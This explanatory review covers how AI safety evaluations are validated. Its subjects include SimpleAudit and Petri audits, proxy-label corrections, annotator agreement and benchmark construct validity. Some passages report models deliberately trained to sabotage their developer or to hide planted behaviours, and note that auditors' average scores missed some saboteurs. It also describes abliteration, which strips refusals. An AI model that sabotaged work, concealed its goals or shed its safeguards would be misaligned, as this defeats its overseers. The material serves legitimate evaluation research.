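When Gautam and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the original models, the target still came first (0.86, against 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge). The result was therefore not due only to the differences that the abliterated models introduced. But the original models ranged from 4 to 35 billion parameters, and the target's share depends on how different the chosen models are. It would probably be smaller for two rival models of the same size, which is the comparison a buyer cares about.

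The analysis also assumes that each role adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If an auditor were harder on one target than on another, that effect would be part of the leftover variation, along with ordinary noise. Such an effect could make the wrong model look safer, and the three values can't rule it out.

### Do repeated runs settle?

Language models give different answers on different runs, so Gautam and colleagues checked how many runs a stable score needs. For the original models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run mean by an average of 8.3 points. With nine runs, the difference fell to 0.9 points. They conclude that ten runs are enough to detect the differences of 5 to 20 points that interest them.

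The fall from 8.3 to 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nine runs came from the same ten that made up the average. Leaving out one of the ten runs moves the average by one-ninth of that run's distance from it, and one-ninth of 8.3 is 0.9, so any score would show the same ninefold drop, however noisy it was.

For one scenario, a ten-run average would typically differ from the average of a very large number of runs by a little under 3 points, given the 8.3 points for a single run. Averaging over eight scenarios should reduce the error to about 1 point if their errors are independent. Ten runs may therefore be enough, but a fresh set of ten would be a better test.

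More runs can't make up for having few scenarios. With eight scenarios, each is worth up to 12.5 points, and a different eight might favour a different model. Gautam and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed because testing many sets would have taken too much computing time, so the variance analysis doesn't cover how scores vary with the choice of scenarios.

A separate experiment by the same researchers suggests that the choice of scenarios can greatly affect the gap between two models' scores. On four sets of Norwegian scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 60 and Google's Gemma 3 of the same size averaged 44. On three English sets, the averages were 84 and 22, so the gap grew from 16 points to 62. However, the sets differed in topic as well as language, and the judge was also a Qwen model, which may have biased the scores towards Qwen3.5.

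### Choosing the judge and the auditor

An agency that wants to keep its data in-house needs a judge it can run on its own computers. Gautam and colleagues tested four such judges by counting how often each gave a mild grade to a conversation that GPT-5 had graded as a severe failure. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, missed 44% of these failures, and the two largest missed about 10%. GPT-5 itself missed 4% when it graded the same conversations again.

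These figures use GPT-5's grades as labels, but the grades weren't checked against human ones. If GPT-5 misses some kind of failure, perhaps a breach of a Norwegian rule it has little information about, a judge that also misses it loses no marks.

Differences between judges matter less when the aim is to compare two models. A strict judge may take 10 points off both, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. The auditor, which plays the user, is a bigger problem because it affects the responses that get graded. When GPT-5 was the auditor, it pushed the scores of all the original models down into a narrow band, and most of the differences between them disappeared. A weak auditor, by contrast, may never ask the question that exposes a failure. In Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, one of the researchers calls this a "Goldilocks problem".

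They advise matching the auditor's ability to that of the models under test. This keeps differences between the models visible, but those differences may only hold for undemanding users. If a stronger auditor makes both models fail, a determined user might too, and an agency would want to know that before choosing either. It would be sensible to report results with at least two auditors.

### The same checks applied to Petri

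To see whether the checks work on other tools, Gautam and colleagues applied them to version 2.0 of Petri, which Anthropic originally built to find worrying behaviour for people to investigate. (Anthropic has since released version 3.0 and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.) Petri grades each conversation on 38 dimensions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because their absolute level depends on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios.

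The dimension "concerning" passed all three checks, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every combination. Two others failed in informative ways:

- **"Unprompted bizarre behaviour"** depended mostly on the target but did not separate original from abliterated models. Its AUROC was 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three sizes. It seems to have measured how capable a model was.
- **"Admirable"** depended at least as much on the judge (0.26) as on the target (0.20).

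The checks can therefore reject a score, which counts in their favour. But they also passed "needs attention", which Gautam and colleagues identify as one of Petri's distractors, a dimension that isn't meant to be used as a measure. It probably passed because conversations with an abliterated model tend to need attention. So passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a dimension measures what a buyer has in mind.

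Gautam and colleagues also set an easy test for Petri as a whole, asking only whether at least one of the 38 dimensions would pass. Of these, 21 fired in fewer than 5% of conversations, if at all.

### Borealis against Gemma 3

Gautam and colleagues then compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Gemma 3 on 36 Norwegian scenarios, again with ten runs each:

| Parameters | Borealis score | Gemma 3 score | Difference in score | Difference in critical rate |
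|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 3.8 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 13.7 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 billion | 42.3 | 35.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 billion | 43.7 | 37.6 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis did better at every size, although the difference at 1 billion parameters is within the noise. At 27 billion, the published variation between runs gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 points for the difference. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of scenarios or auditor.

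The paper concludes that which model is safer depends on the kind of scenario and the measure of risk. Its main evidence is the scenarios about the Norwegian language, where Borealis had a higher rate of critical failures than Gemma 3 at three of the four sizes. But the differences were only 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The published figures imply eight language scenarios, or 80 graded conversations per model, so Borealis had just two or three more critical failures at each of those sizes, which could easily be chance. The evidence that Borealis had fewer critical failures in healthcare and public services is stronger, at least for the 4-billion-parameter models, where the differences were 30 and 27 percentage points.

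A ranking also wouldn't show how badly both models did. Even the best one, Borealis with 27 billion parameters, failed critically in 15.3% of conversations and got a passing grade in only 21.7%. Another auditor might have produced different figures, but an agency should read some of those conversations before deploying either model. Gautam and colleagues say the comparison is meant for expert review and is not a recommendation to buy.

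### Planting a flaw and looking for it

Abliteration is one way to create a known difference. Another is to build a "model organism", which is a model given a specific flaw, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. Researchers can then check whether a test detects the flaw.

Anthropic used this approach to test Bloom, a tool that writes scenarios for a chosen behaviour and measures how often a model shows it. The researchers gave a Claude model hidden instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, and Bloom separated it from the ordinary model in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, they read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so Bloom's result was correct. The conversations from the other nine cases are worth reading just as closely, because a test can also separate two models for the wrong reason.

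Planted flaws also show which kinds of failure a test misses. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that evaluations built by an AI agent distinguished models with planted behaviours from models without them in 88% of runs. The evaluations failed mainly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, and a coarse contrast would not reliably show whether a test detects those.

Average scores can miss rare behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. They ran Petri on all five, and its average scores and written summaries exposed only one saboteur. A human auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores, some of which contained open statements of intent to sabotage. Petri had usually flagged those conversations correctly,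 but averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence.

The harmless models in this experiment also misbehaved more than Anthropic's public models. Compared with the public Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out, but so would the two harmless models. A large gap in scores may therefore depend as much on the comparison model as on the test.

### Do results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones?

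The way researchers plant a flaw strongly affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, making 56 models. They taught the behaviour with either documents describing it or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. Averaged over the tools it could use, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest of the four types of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although all four types had the same 14 behaviours.

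The ranking of tools also changed with the type of model, so someone who tested them on only one type could easily pick the wrong tool. The best technique overall was having the model continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant, with a second AI writing the prompts (58.0%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat). But on the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Giving the investigator Petri's results slightly lowered its overall success, to 30.9%, partly because it followed Petri's leads and explored less on its own.

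*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how easily a behaviour could be identified even after matching how often the models showed it, so frequency alone doesn't explain why some models were easier. An "activation oracle", an AI model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs.

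Artificial flaws can make a tool look better or worse than it is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on one narrow topic leaves unusually strong traces inside it, which makes the flaw too easy to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that one method of reading a model's internal activity worked less well on models that the training had damaged. Both results concern tools that look inside a model, so they don't apply directly to SimpleAudit, which uses only conversations. But the AuditBench results show that the outcome of a conversation-based audit can also depend on how the flaw was introduced.

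One option is to use a flaw that nobody created for the test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often make false statements about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, so they seem to have the knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, selected 90 of them for the main test and collected over 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

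Some results from AuditBench did carry over. Having a model continue plain text, the best technique in AuditBench, was also among the most reliable ways to get true answers from the censored models. Asking a censored model to judge whether its own answers were false worked almost as well as asking an uncensored one. However, no technique eliminated all the false answers.

Using natural flaws also has drawbacks. Casademunt and colleagues took their reference facts from GPT-4.1-mini and had another model verify them, so the ground truth again depends on AI models. Because they also chose the questions on which Qwen3 did worst, the results describe its most heavily censored answers rather than its usual behaviour.

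Censorship would still be a useful second contrast for SimpleAudit. Whereas an abliterated model would comply with a dangerous request, a censored model often gives a fluent, false answer, so a score that only counted refusals would not detect the problem. The judge should come from outside the Qwen family, since a judge trained to repeat the same falsehoods might grade them as safe.

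## How much does a small set of direct labels help?

SimpleAudit's checks work without labels, but an agency can't use them to determine what share of a chatbot's answers deserve trust. A few hundred direct labels can help. The agency applies an inexpensive proxy to every case, has people label a small sample of the same cases, and uses that sample to measure the proxy's errors and correct its overall figure.

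### Correcting for the proxy's error rates

Suppose TOKI checks a large number of correct predictions and labels 70% of them trustworthy. These include trustworthy predictions that it recognised and untrustworthy ones that it missed. If θ is the share that really are trustworthy, then

observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the misclassification correction:

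true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. With TOKI's sensitivity of 0.938 and specificity of 0.737, the observed 70% becomes 0.437 / 0.675, or about 65%. As a check, if 647 of 1,000 predictions are trustworthy, TOKI would approve about 607 of them and about 93 of the 353 untrustworthy ones, for a total of 700.

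If more than about 81% of predictions are trustworthy, TOKI wrongly rejects more predictions than it wrongly approves, so the raw figure is too low and the correction raises it.

The estimate of 65% is much less certain than it looks, because the specificity rests on only 19 cases. The ends of its 95% confidence interval, 0.51 and 0.88, give corrected rates of 47% and 71%. Lee and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the sensitivity. When the proxy has scored a very large number of cases, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

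[(1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled untrustworthy and trustworthy cases. With their adjustments for small samples, the interval for TOKI is about 50% to 73%. The 19 untrustworthy cases account for about nine-tenths of the variance. If the 245 direct labels had been split almost evenly between the two classes, the margin of error would have been about 6 points instead of 11.

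Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. However, the corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval is narrower because the part below zero is cut off. If the same judge had approved 70% of the answers, the variance formula implies that an interval that narrow would require about 540 labels.

Simulation can also give the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar, and measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers redrew the papers and the error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

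### Using the same error rates elsewhere

The misclassification correction works even if trustworthy predictions are more common in the labelled set than in the new cases, as in the TOKI example (92% versus 65%). But it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In Tung and colleagues' benchmark, TOKI's specificity with LIME ranges from 0.64 to 0.78 across the five datasets. The correction would change an observed rate of 70% to between 55% and 66%, depending on which dataset's error rates one used.

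Comparing two models is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to questions with known answers. For biology, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on Gemma's answers but 1.38 on Qwen's, where 1 means no better than chance. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers can make the worse model look better, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons the confidence interval wrongly excluded the true order. In simulations with a weak judge, sharing error rates between two sufficiently different models gave a worse comparison than no correction.

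It's therefore safer to label some answers from each model. Fiedler points out that this is also the only way to find out whether sharing would have been safe, so sharing saves much less than hoped.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate error rates. It adds the average gap between label and proxy to the proxy's overall average:

estimate = proxy's average on all cases + average of (label − proxy) on the labelled cases

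Suppose an AI judge approves 90% of 10,000 answers. People label a random sample of 200 and approve 82%, while the judge approves 88% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is 6 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the approval rate for all 10,000 answers is 0.90 + (0.82 − 0.88) = 0.84.

As Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in *The Measurement Revolution?*, the judge can be badly biased without biasing the estimate. But the labelled cases must represent the rest. If staff had picked the 200 answers that looked most interesting, the 6-point gap might not apply to the other 9,800. The labels also have to come from the same population. Last year's labels may give the wrong gap for this year's answers, even if the judge's error rates haven't changed, because the gap depends on how many answers are good.

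The confidence interval comes from adding two variances:

variance = variance of the gap / number of labelled cases + variance of the proxy / number of all cases

Suppose that, among the 200 labeled answers, the judge approved 16 that people rejected and rejected 4 that people approved. The variance of the gap is then about 0.096, and the 95% interval for the estimate is 80% to 88%. The 200 labels alone would give 77% to 87%. Without the judge, an interval as narrow as the first would take about 300 labels, so using the judge saves about 100.

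### When the proxy saves few labels

If the judge had disagreed with people on 40 of the 200 answers instead of 20, with the same average gap, the interval would have been wider than with the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the proxy a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (proxy's average on the unlabelled cases − proxy's average on the labelled ones)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 ignores the proxy. The user picks the λ that minimizes the variance, so a useless proxy gets a weight near zero.

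The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between proxy and label. Dell and Rambachan give a formula for how many labels the combined data are worth, where m is the number of labelled cases and N the number of all cases:

effective labels = m × N / (m + (N − m) × (1 − ρ²))

With 10,000 cases, 200 direct labels are as informative as 219 if the proxy's correlation with them is 0.3, 309 if it is 0.6, and 970 if it is 0.9. TOKI's verdicts have a correlation of about 0.57 with the 245 direct labels. Running TOKI on a very large number of similar predictions would therefore make those labels as informative as about 360, which would help but not replace annotators.

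Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives a smaller variance than the misclassification correction unless the judge is perfect. They tested both methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. With the misclassification correction they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information.

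But 10% of the votes was only about 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models, and a rough calculation gives intervals of 23 to 26 points from those labels alone. This suggests that using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges didn't reduce the number of labels needed, because they agreed too poorly with the voters.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the misclassification correction. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested would have beaten a direct estimate from the same labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did beat the direct estimate. Their formula implies that, when half the answers are good, a judge with equal error rates on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using this way. When 90% of the answers are good, the threshold rises to 93%.

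### Which cases to label

Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred good labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question if the proxy is reasonably accurate. But a random sample of that size is not much use for studying rare failures. If 2% of predictions are untrustworthy, a random sample of 200 predictions will include about four of them.

The remedy is to label a larger share of the suspicious cases and then reweight. Suppose TOKI flags 1,000 of 10,000 predictions. An annotator labels 100 of the flagged predictions and finds 50 untrustworthy, then labels 100 of the other 9,000 and finds 2. Each labeled flagged prediction represents 10 predictions and each labeled unflagged one represents 90, so the estimated total is 50 × 10 + 2 × 90 = 680, or 6.8%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 52 out of 200, or 26%. A simple random sample of 200 would have contained about 14 untrustworthy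 predictions instead of 52.

The estimate is weakest for the cases that TOKI missed. Only two were found, so the true total among the unflagged predictions could be anywhere from about 50 to 630. Labelling only flagged predictions would reveal none of these misses, and weighting could not correct for that, so every case needs a known, nonzero chance of being selected. For the same reason, Dell and Rambachan warn against labelling only texts that contain certain keywords. They suggest oversampling cases that are hard for the proxy, such as those where several models give different answers.

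An evaluator who chooses which cases to label based on earlier results needs a method designed for that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation of AI assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the labels already collected.

It also matters who provides the labels. Because the proxy covers most cases, an evaluator can afford experts for the sample, and 200 careful labels from clinicians may be worth more than 2,000 hurried ones from crowdworkers. But even experts can't judge some qualities from the material alone. Dell and Rambachan give the example of satellite images too coarse to show which crop is growing, so someone has to visit the field. Similarly, an expert can say whether a classifier's listed reasons look sensible, but finding out whether it works properly may mean waiting to see what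 happens when it is used.

Outcomes are often known for only some cases, which may not represent the rest. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. Correcting a proxy with repayment records alone assumes that the two groups are alike.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

Before using labels to correct a proxy, an evaluator should have at least two people label some of the same cases. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common. Suppose two annotators each call 92% of predictions trustworthy and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

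κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here Cohen's κ is only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's κ suits two fixed annotators choosing between unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works for rating scales, more than two annotators and missing ratings.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement figure corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the share may not be typical. The paper recommends an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system. The HateXplain rationales, at 0.49, would fall below both thresholds.

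Low agreement may be purely the result of careless mistakes by annotators, but it may also mean that the instructions are vague or that more than one answer is reasonable.

### Validating AI judges when people disagree

Researchers often check an AI judge by testing whether it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), agreement (κ) was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous labels, but the comparison covered only 30 items.

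A judge can also make mistakes of its own when its kappa with a person is close to the kappa between two people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify what models did with a claim after a user disputed it. For this label, κ was 0.52 between judge and person and 0.54 between two people, which the researchers took as a sign that the distinction was difficult. But when both people chose the same one of the four categories, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. When the categories were reduced to keeping or dropping the claim, it matched them 85.2% of the time. The judge was therefore usable for the two-way distinction but poor at the four-way one.

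The test can't rely only on cases with full agreement, though, because there may be few of them. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that the usual way of collecting labels causes part of the problem. Annotators must pick one answer even when they consider two reasonable, and people and AI judges may settle such cases differently. Suppose that of 100 comments, 60 are harmless, 20 are toxic and 20 could reasonably be called either, and that people who have to choose call the borderline ones harmless. Judge A calls the borderline comments toxic and gets everything else right, so it agrees with people on 80 comments. Judge B calls them harmless but misses half of the clearly toxic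 comments, so it agrees with people on 90. Judge B scores higher even though it makes ten clear mistakes and judge A makes none.

Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, they found that the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. On a toxicity task, the best judge by their measure, Mistral Small, ranked second to last by the usual one. They also prove that nobody can work out the full sets of reasonable answers from forced choices alone, unless the instructions say what to do when several answers fit. A simple fix for a yes-or-no question is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

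Recording who gave each label matters more for trustworthiness than for most other labels. If an engineer and an oncologist both judge a cancer detector, a majority vote would describe neither person's situation. It would be better to correct the proxy separately for each group, although each group then needs its own sample.

### What the corrected score estimates

Both corrections assume the labels are correct. Dell and Rambachan note that labels with arbitrary errors can't correct a proxy's arbitrary errors. Annotators' random mistakes may average out, but a mistake they all share stays in the corrected estimate.

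Tung and colleagues say their labels "reflect human perceptions of trustworthiness". The corrected 65% therefore estimates the share of predictions that such annotators would have found plausible after seeing LIME's explanations. Ten thousand more labels of the same kind would narrow the interval around that estimate, but they would not measure how many predictions rest on good reasons.

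## Do safety and trustworthiness benchmarks measure what they are named for?

Nobody can directly observe qualities such as safety, honesty or fairness, so any benchmark named after one of them can have precise labels for the wrong quality. AI researchers have recently begun to check such benchmarks with the tests psychologists use for construct validity.

### Coverage, prediction and construct validity

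*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes several ways to show that a test is valid. One is to establish content validity by showing that the items are a fair sample of everything the tester cares about. A privacy benchmark that asked only about credit card numbers would lack content validity because it would leave out medical records and home addresses.

Another way to validate a benchmark is to check whether its score predicts an outside criterion. For example, a block test may predict which applicants will do a job well, even though the employer doesn't care whether they can manipulate blocks. For a chatbot, the criterion might be the number of harmful answers that users report in its first six months.

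Defending a benchmark by its coverage requires an agreed account of what the quality includes, and defending it by what it predicts requires a criterion that is better than the benchmark itself. These are often missing. For example, user reports would be a poor criterion for privacy leaks, because the person whose data leaked may never find out.

When no criterion is good enough, the tester has to assess construct validity by asking which quality would explain the whole pattern of results. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test could measure anxiety or concern about academic success. If it also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with students' career aims, then anxiety explains the pattern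 better than concern about academic success does.

A test can become more trusted than the criterion that first supported it. People first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, and now they trust it more than touch. The thermometer also gave consistent melting points for the same material, and physicists eventually had a theory of heat that explained why it worked. No proxy for trustworthiness has comparable support, but a benchmark that did could in principle come to be trusted more than human judgements.

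### Two qualities and two methods

Every test combines a quality with a method of measuring it, and the score can reflect either. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes separating the two by measuring at least two qualities with at least two methods each. Different measures of one quality should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different qualities should agree less (discriminant validity).

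In an invented example, a researcher tests many language models for honesty and fairness. Each quality has a multiple-choice quiz and a set of open questions that an AI judge grades. These are the correlations between the four scores across the models:

| | Honesty, quiz | Fairness, quiz | Honesty, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, quiz | 0.75 | | |
| Honesty, AI judge | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Fairness, AI judge | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

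A model's fairness quiz score predicts its honesty quiz score far better (correlation 0.75) than its score on the other honesty test does (correlation 0.30).

A simple model shows how large the method's influence could be. Suppose each score is the sum of a part due to the quality, a part due to the method, and noise, in the same proportions for all four scores. Suppose also that the methods are unrelated to each other and to the qualities.

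- Two scores for the same quality from different methods have only the quality in common, so its share of the variation is 0.30.
- Two scores for different qualities from different methods have only the overlap between honesty and fairness in common, which contributes 0.20.
- Two scores for different qualities from the same method have that overlap and the method in common, so the method's share is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55.

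Honesty accounts for 30% of the variation in scores on the honesty quiz, the quiz format for 55%, and noise for the remaining 15%. A company that chose the model with the highest score would therefore mostly be selecting for skill at quizzes. That skill is a stable property of a model, so the score could still have the instrumental validity that SimpleAudit's developers looked for.

Real data can look worse, as in the results Campbell and Fiske reprint from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's honesty and courtesy and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The two measures of honesty correlated at 0.12, while the children's ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74. Noise explains some of the low correlation between the honesty measures. Their reliability (how well each agrees with itself) was 0.80 for the ratings and 0.38 for the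 association test, so the highest correlation one could expect between them is √(0.80 × 0.38), or 0.55, which is still far above 0.12.

### Does the quality exist?

A score can correlate with a quality without measuring it. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a stricter standard than correlation. As *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, a test is valid if and only if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand.

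A tendency to refuse harmful requests might meet it too, since developers deliberately train it into their models. Researchers can even remove that tendency, using a technique called abliteration, and see whether a score changes. Trustworthiness is much less likely to meet it. Under Kästner and colleagues' definition, trustworthiness depends on the user and the context as well as the system, so it is hard to see how it could be one thing inside a model that causes its answers.

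### What reviewers found in published benchmarks

Most benchmark builders offer much less evidence than these standards require. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data.

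Benchmark data can have hidden peculiarities. People who write questions for a mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on those questions doesn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity. This figure is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar qualities, which is the minimum for convergent evidence, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers who examined the same 46 papers was only 0.52 after correction for chance.

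*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found similar problems. It reports that 81% tested only risks that developers already knew about, 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates and 68% used single exchanges instead of conversations. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those justified their scale.

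Yu and colleagues call the typical safety score a "proxy-of-a-proxy". The developer first replaces safety with a set of prompts, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and then replaces the model's responses with a number, such as the share it refused. Each replacement can weaken the score's link to real harm. If a model refuses 95% of requests in each of two categories, but users make requests in one category 100 times as often, the model will give 100 times as many harmful answers in that category.

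The proposed remedy is to multiply the failure rate by how often such requests occur in real use. This can help, but the result may reflect how widely a model is used as well as how safe it is. Yu and colleagues tried a version of this on chatbots' replies to American teenagers and estimated that the potential harm in suicide-attempt scenarios was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Claude Sonnet 5. However, both models gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated 20 times as many conversations, so its potential harm per conversation was about 30% lower. A health agency could use the 14-fold difference to decide where to act first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

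Evidence from real use is scarce partly because the people who have it may not compare it with benchmark scores. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who often did not know whether anyone used their work. Those in industry did their own safety evaluations with user logs, user feedback and deliberate attacks, not published benchmarks. Five people are too few to represent the field, but if their experience is common, few companies are checking whether benchmark scores predict what appears in their logs.

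### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety benchmark should measure something other than how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models of the time. (Ren later led the work on the MASK honesty benchmark.) Their method had three steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on 12 standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and common-sense questions.
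2. Combine these into one capabilities score, using the weighted sum along which the models differ most. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the test results.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
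| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving responses that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues judge whether a correlation is high by comparing it with the average correlation between ability tests, 0.675. This comparison is a little unfair, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical ability test should correlate with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA, unlike Chatbot Arena, come close even to this higher figure, so they ranked these models almost as an ordinary ability test would.

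The paper's title refers to presenting general capability gains as progress on safety. A developer could do this without bad intentions by training a larger model and reporting its higher TruthfulQA score.

Sometimes a different formula can fix the problem. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it should be right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One popular measure, the Brier score, adds two parts together:

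Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p × (1 − p)

The expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), where c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is 0 for each. But the second term is 0.09 for the 90% model and 0.24 for the 60% model, so the more accurate model gets the better "calibration" score. Among the chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.955, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on the first term.

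### Do benchmarks with the same name agree?

In September 2026, a larger study compared safety benchmarks with one another as well as with tests of ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the quality each was supposed to measure. They then left out four on which the models barely differed and four whose rankings disagreed with HELM, an established collection of results. (The comparison with HELM covered only three models, so it is weak grounds for leaving anything out.)

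Among the remaining 48, ability tests with the same name correlated well. However, knowledge tests correlated about as well with reasoning tests as with each other, so the two names do not seem to refer to separate abilities. In contrast, safety benchmarks with the same name often failed to correlate positively. Correlations between pairs of refusal benchmarks were often close to zero or negative, as were those between pairs of bias benchmarks. Someone who chose between two models using one bias benchmark might therefore have made the opposite choice using another.

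One distinction that held up was between refusal benchmarks, which reward models for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks, which reward them for answering harmless ones. The two kinds ranked models in roughly opposite orders, as one would expect if models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones.

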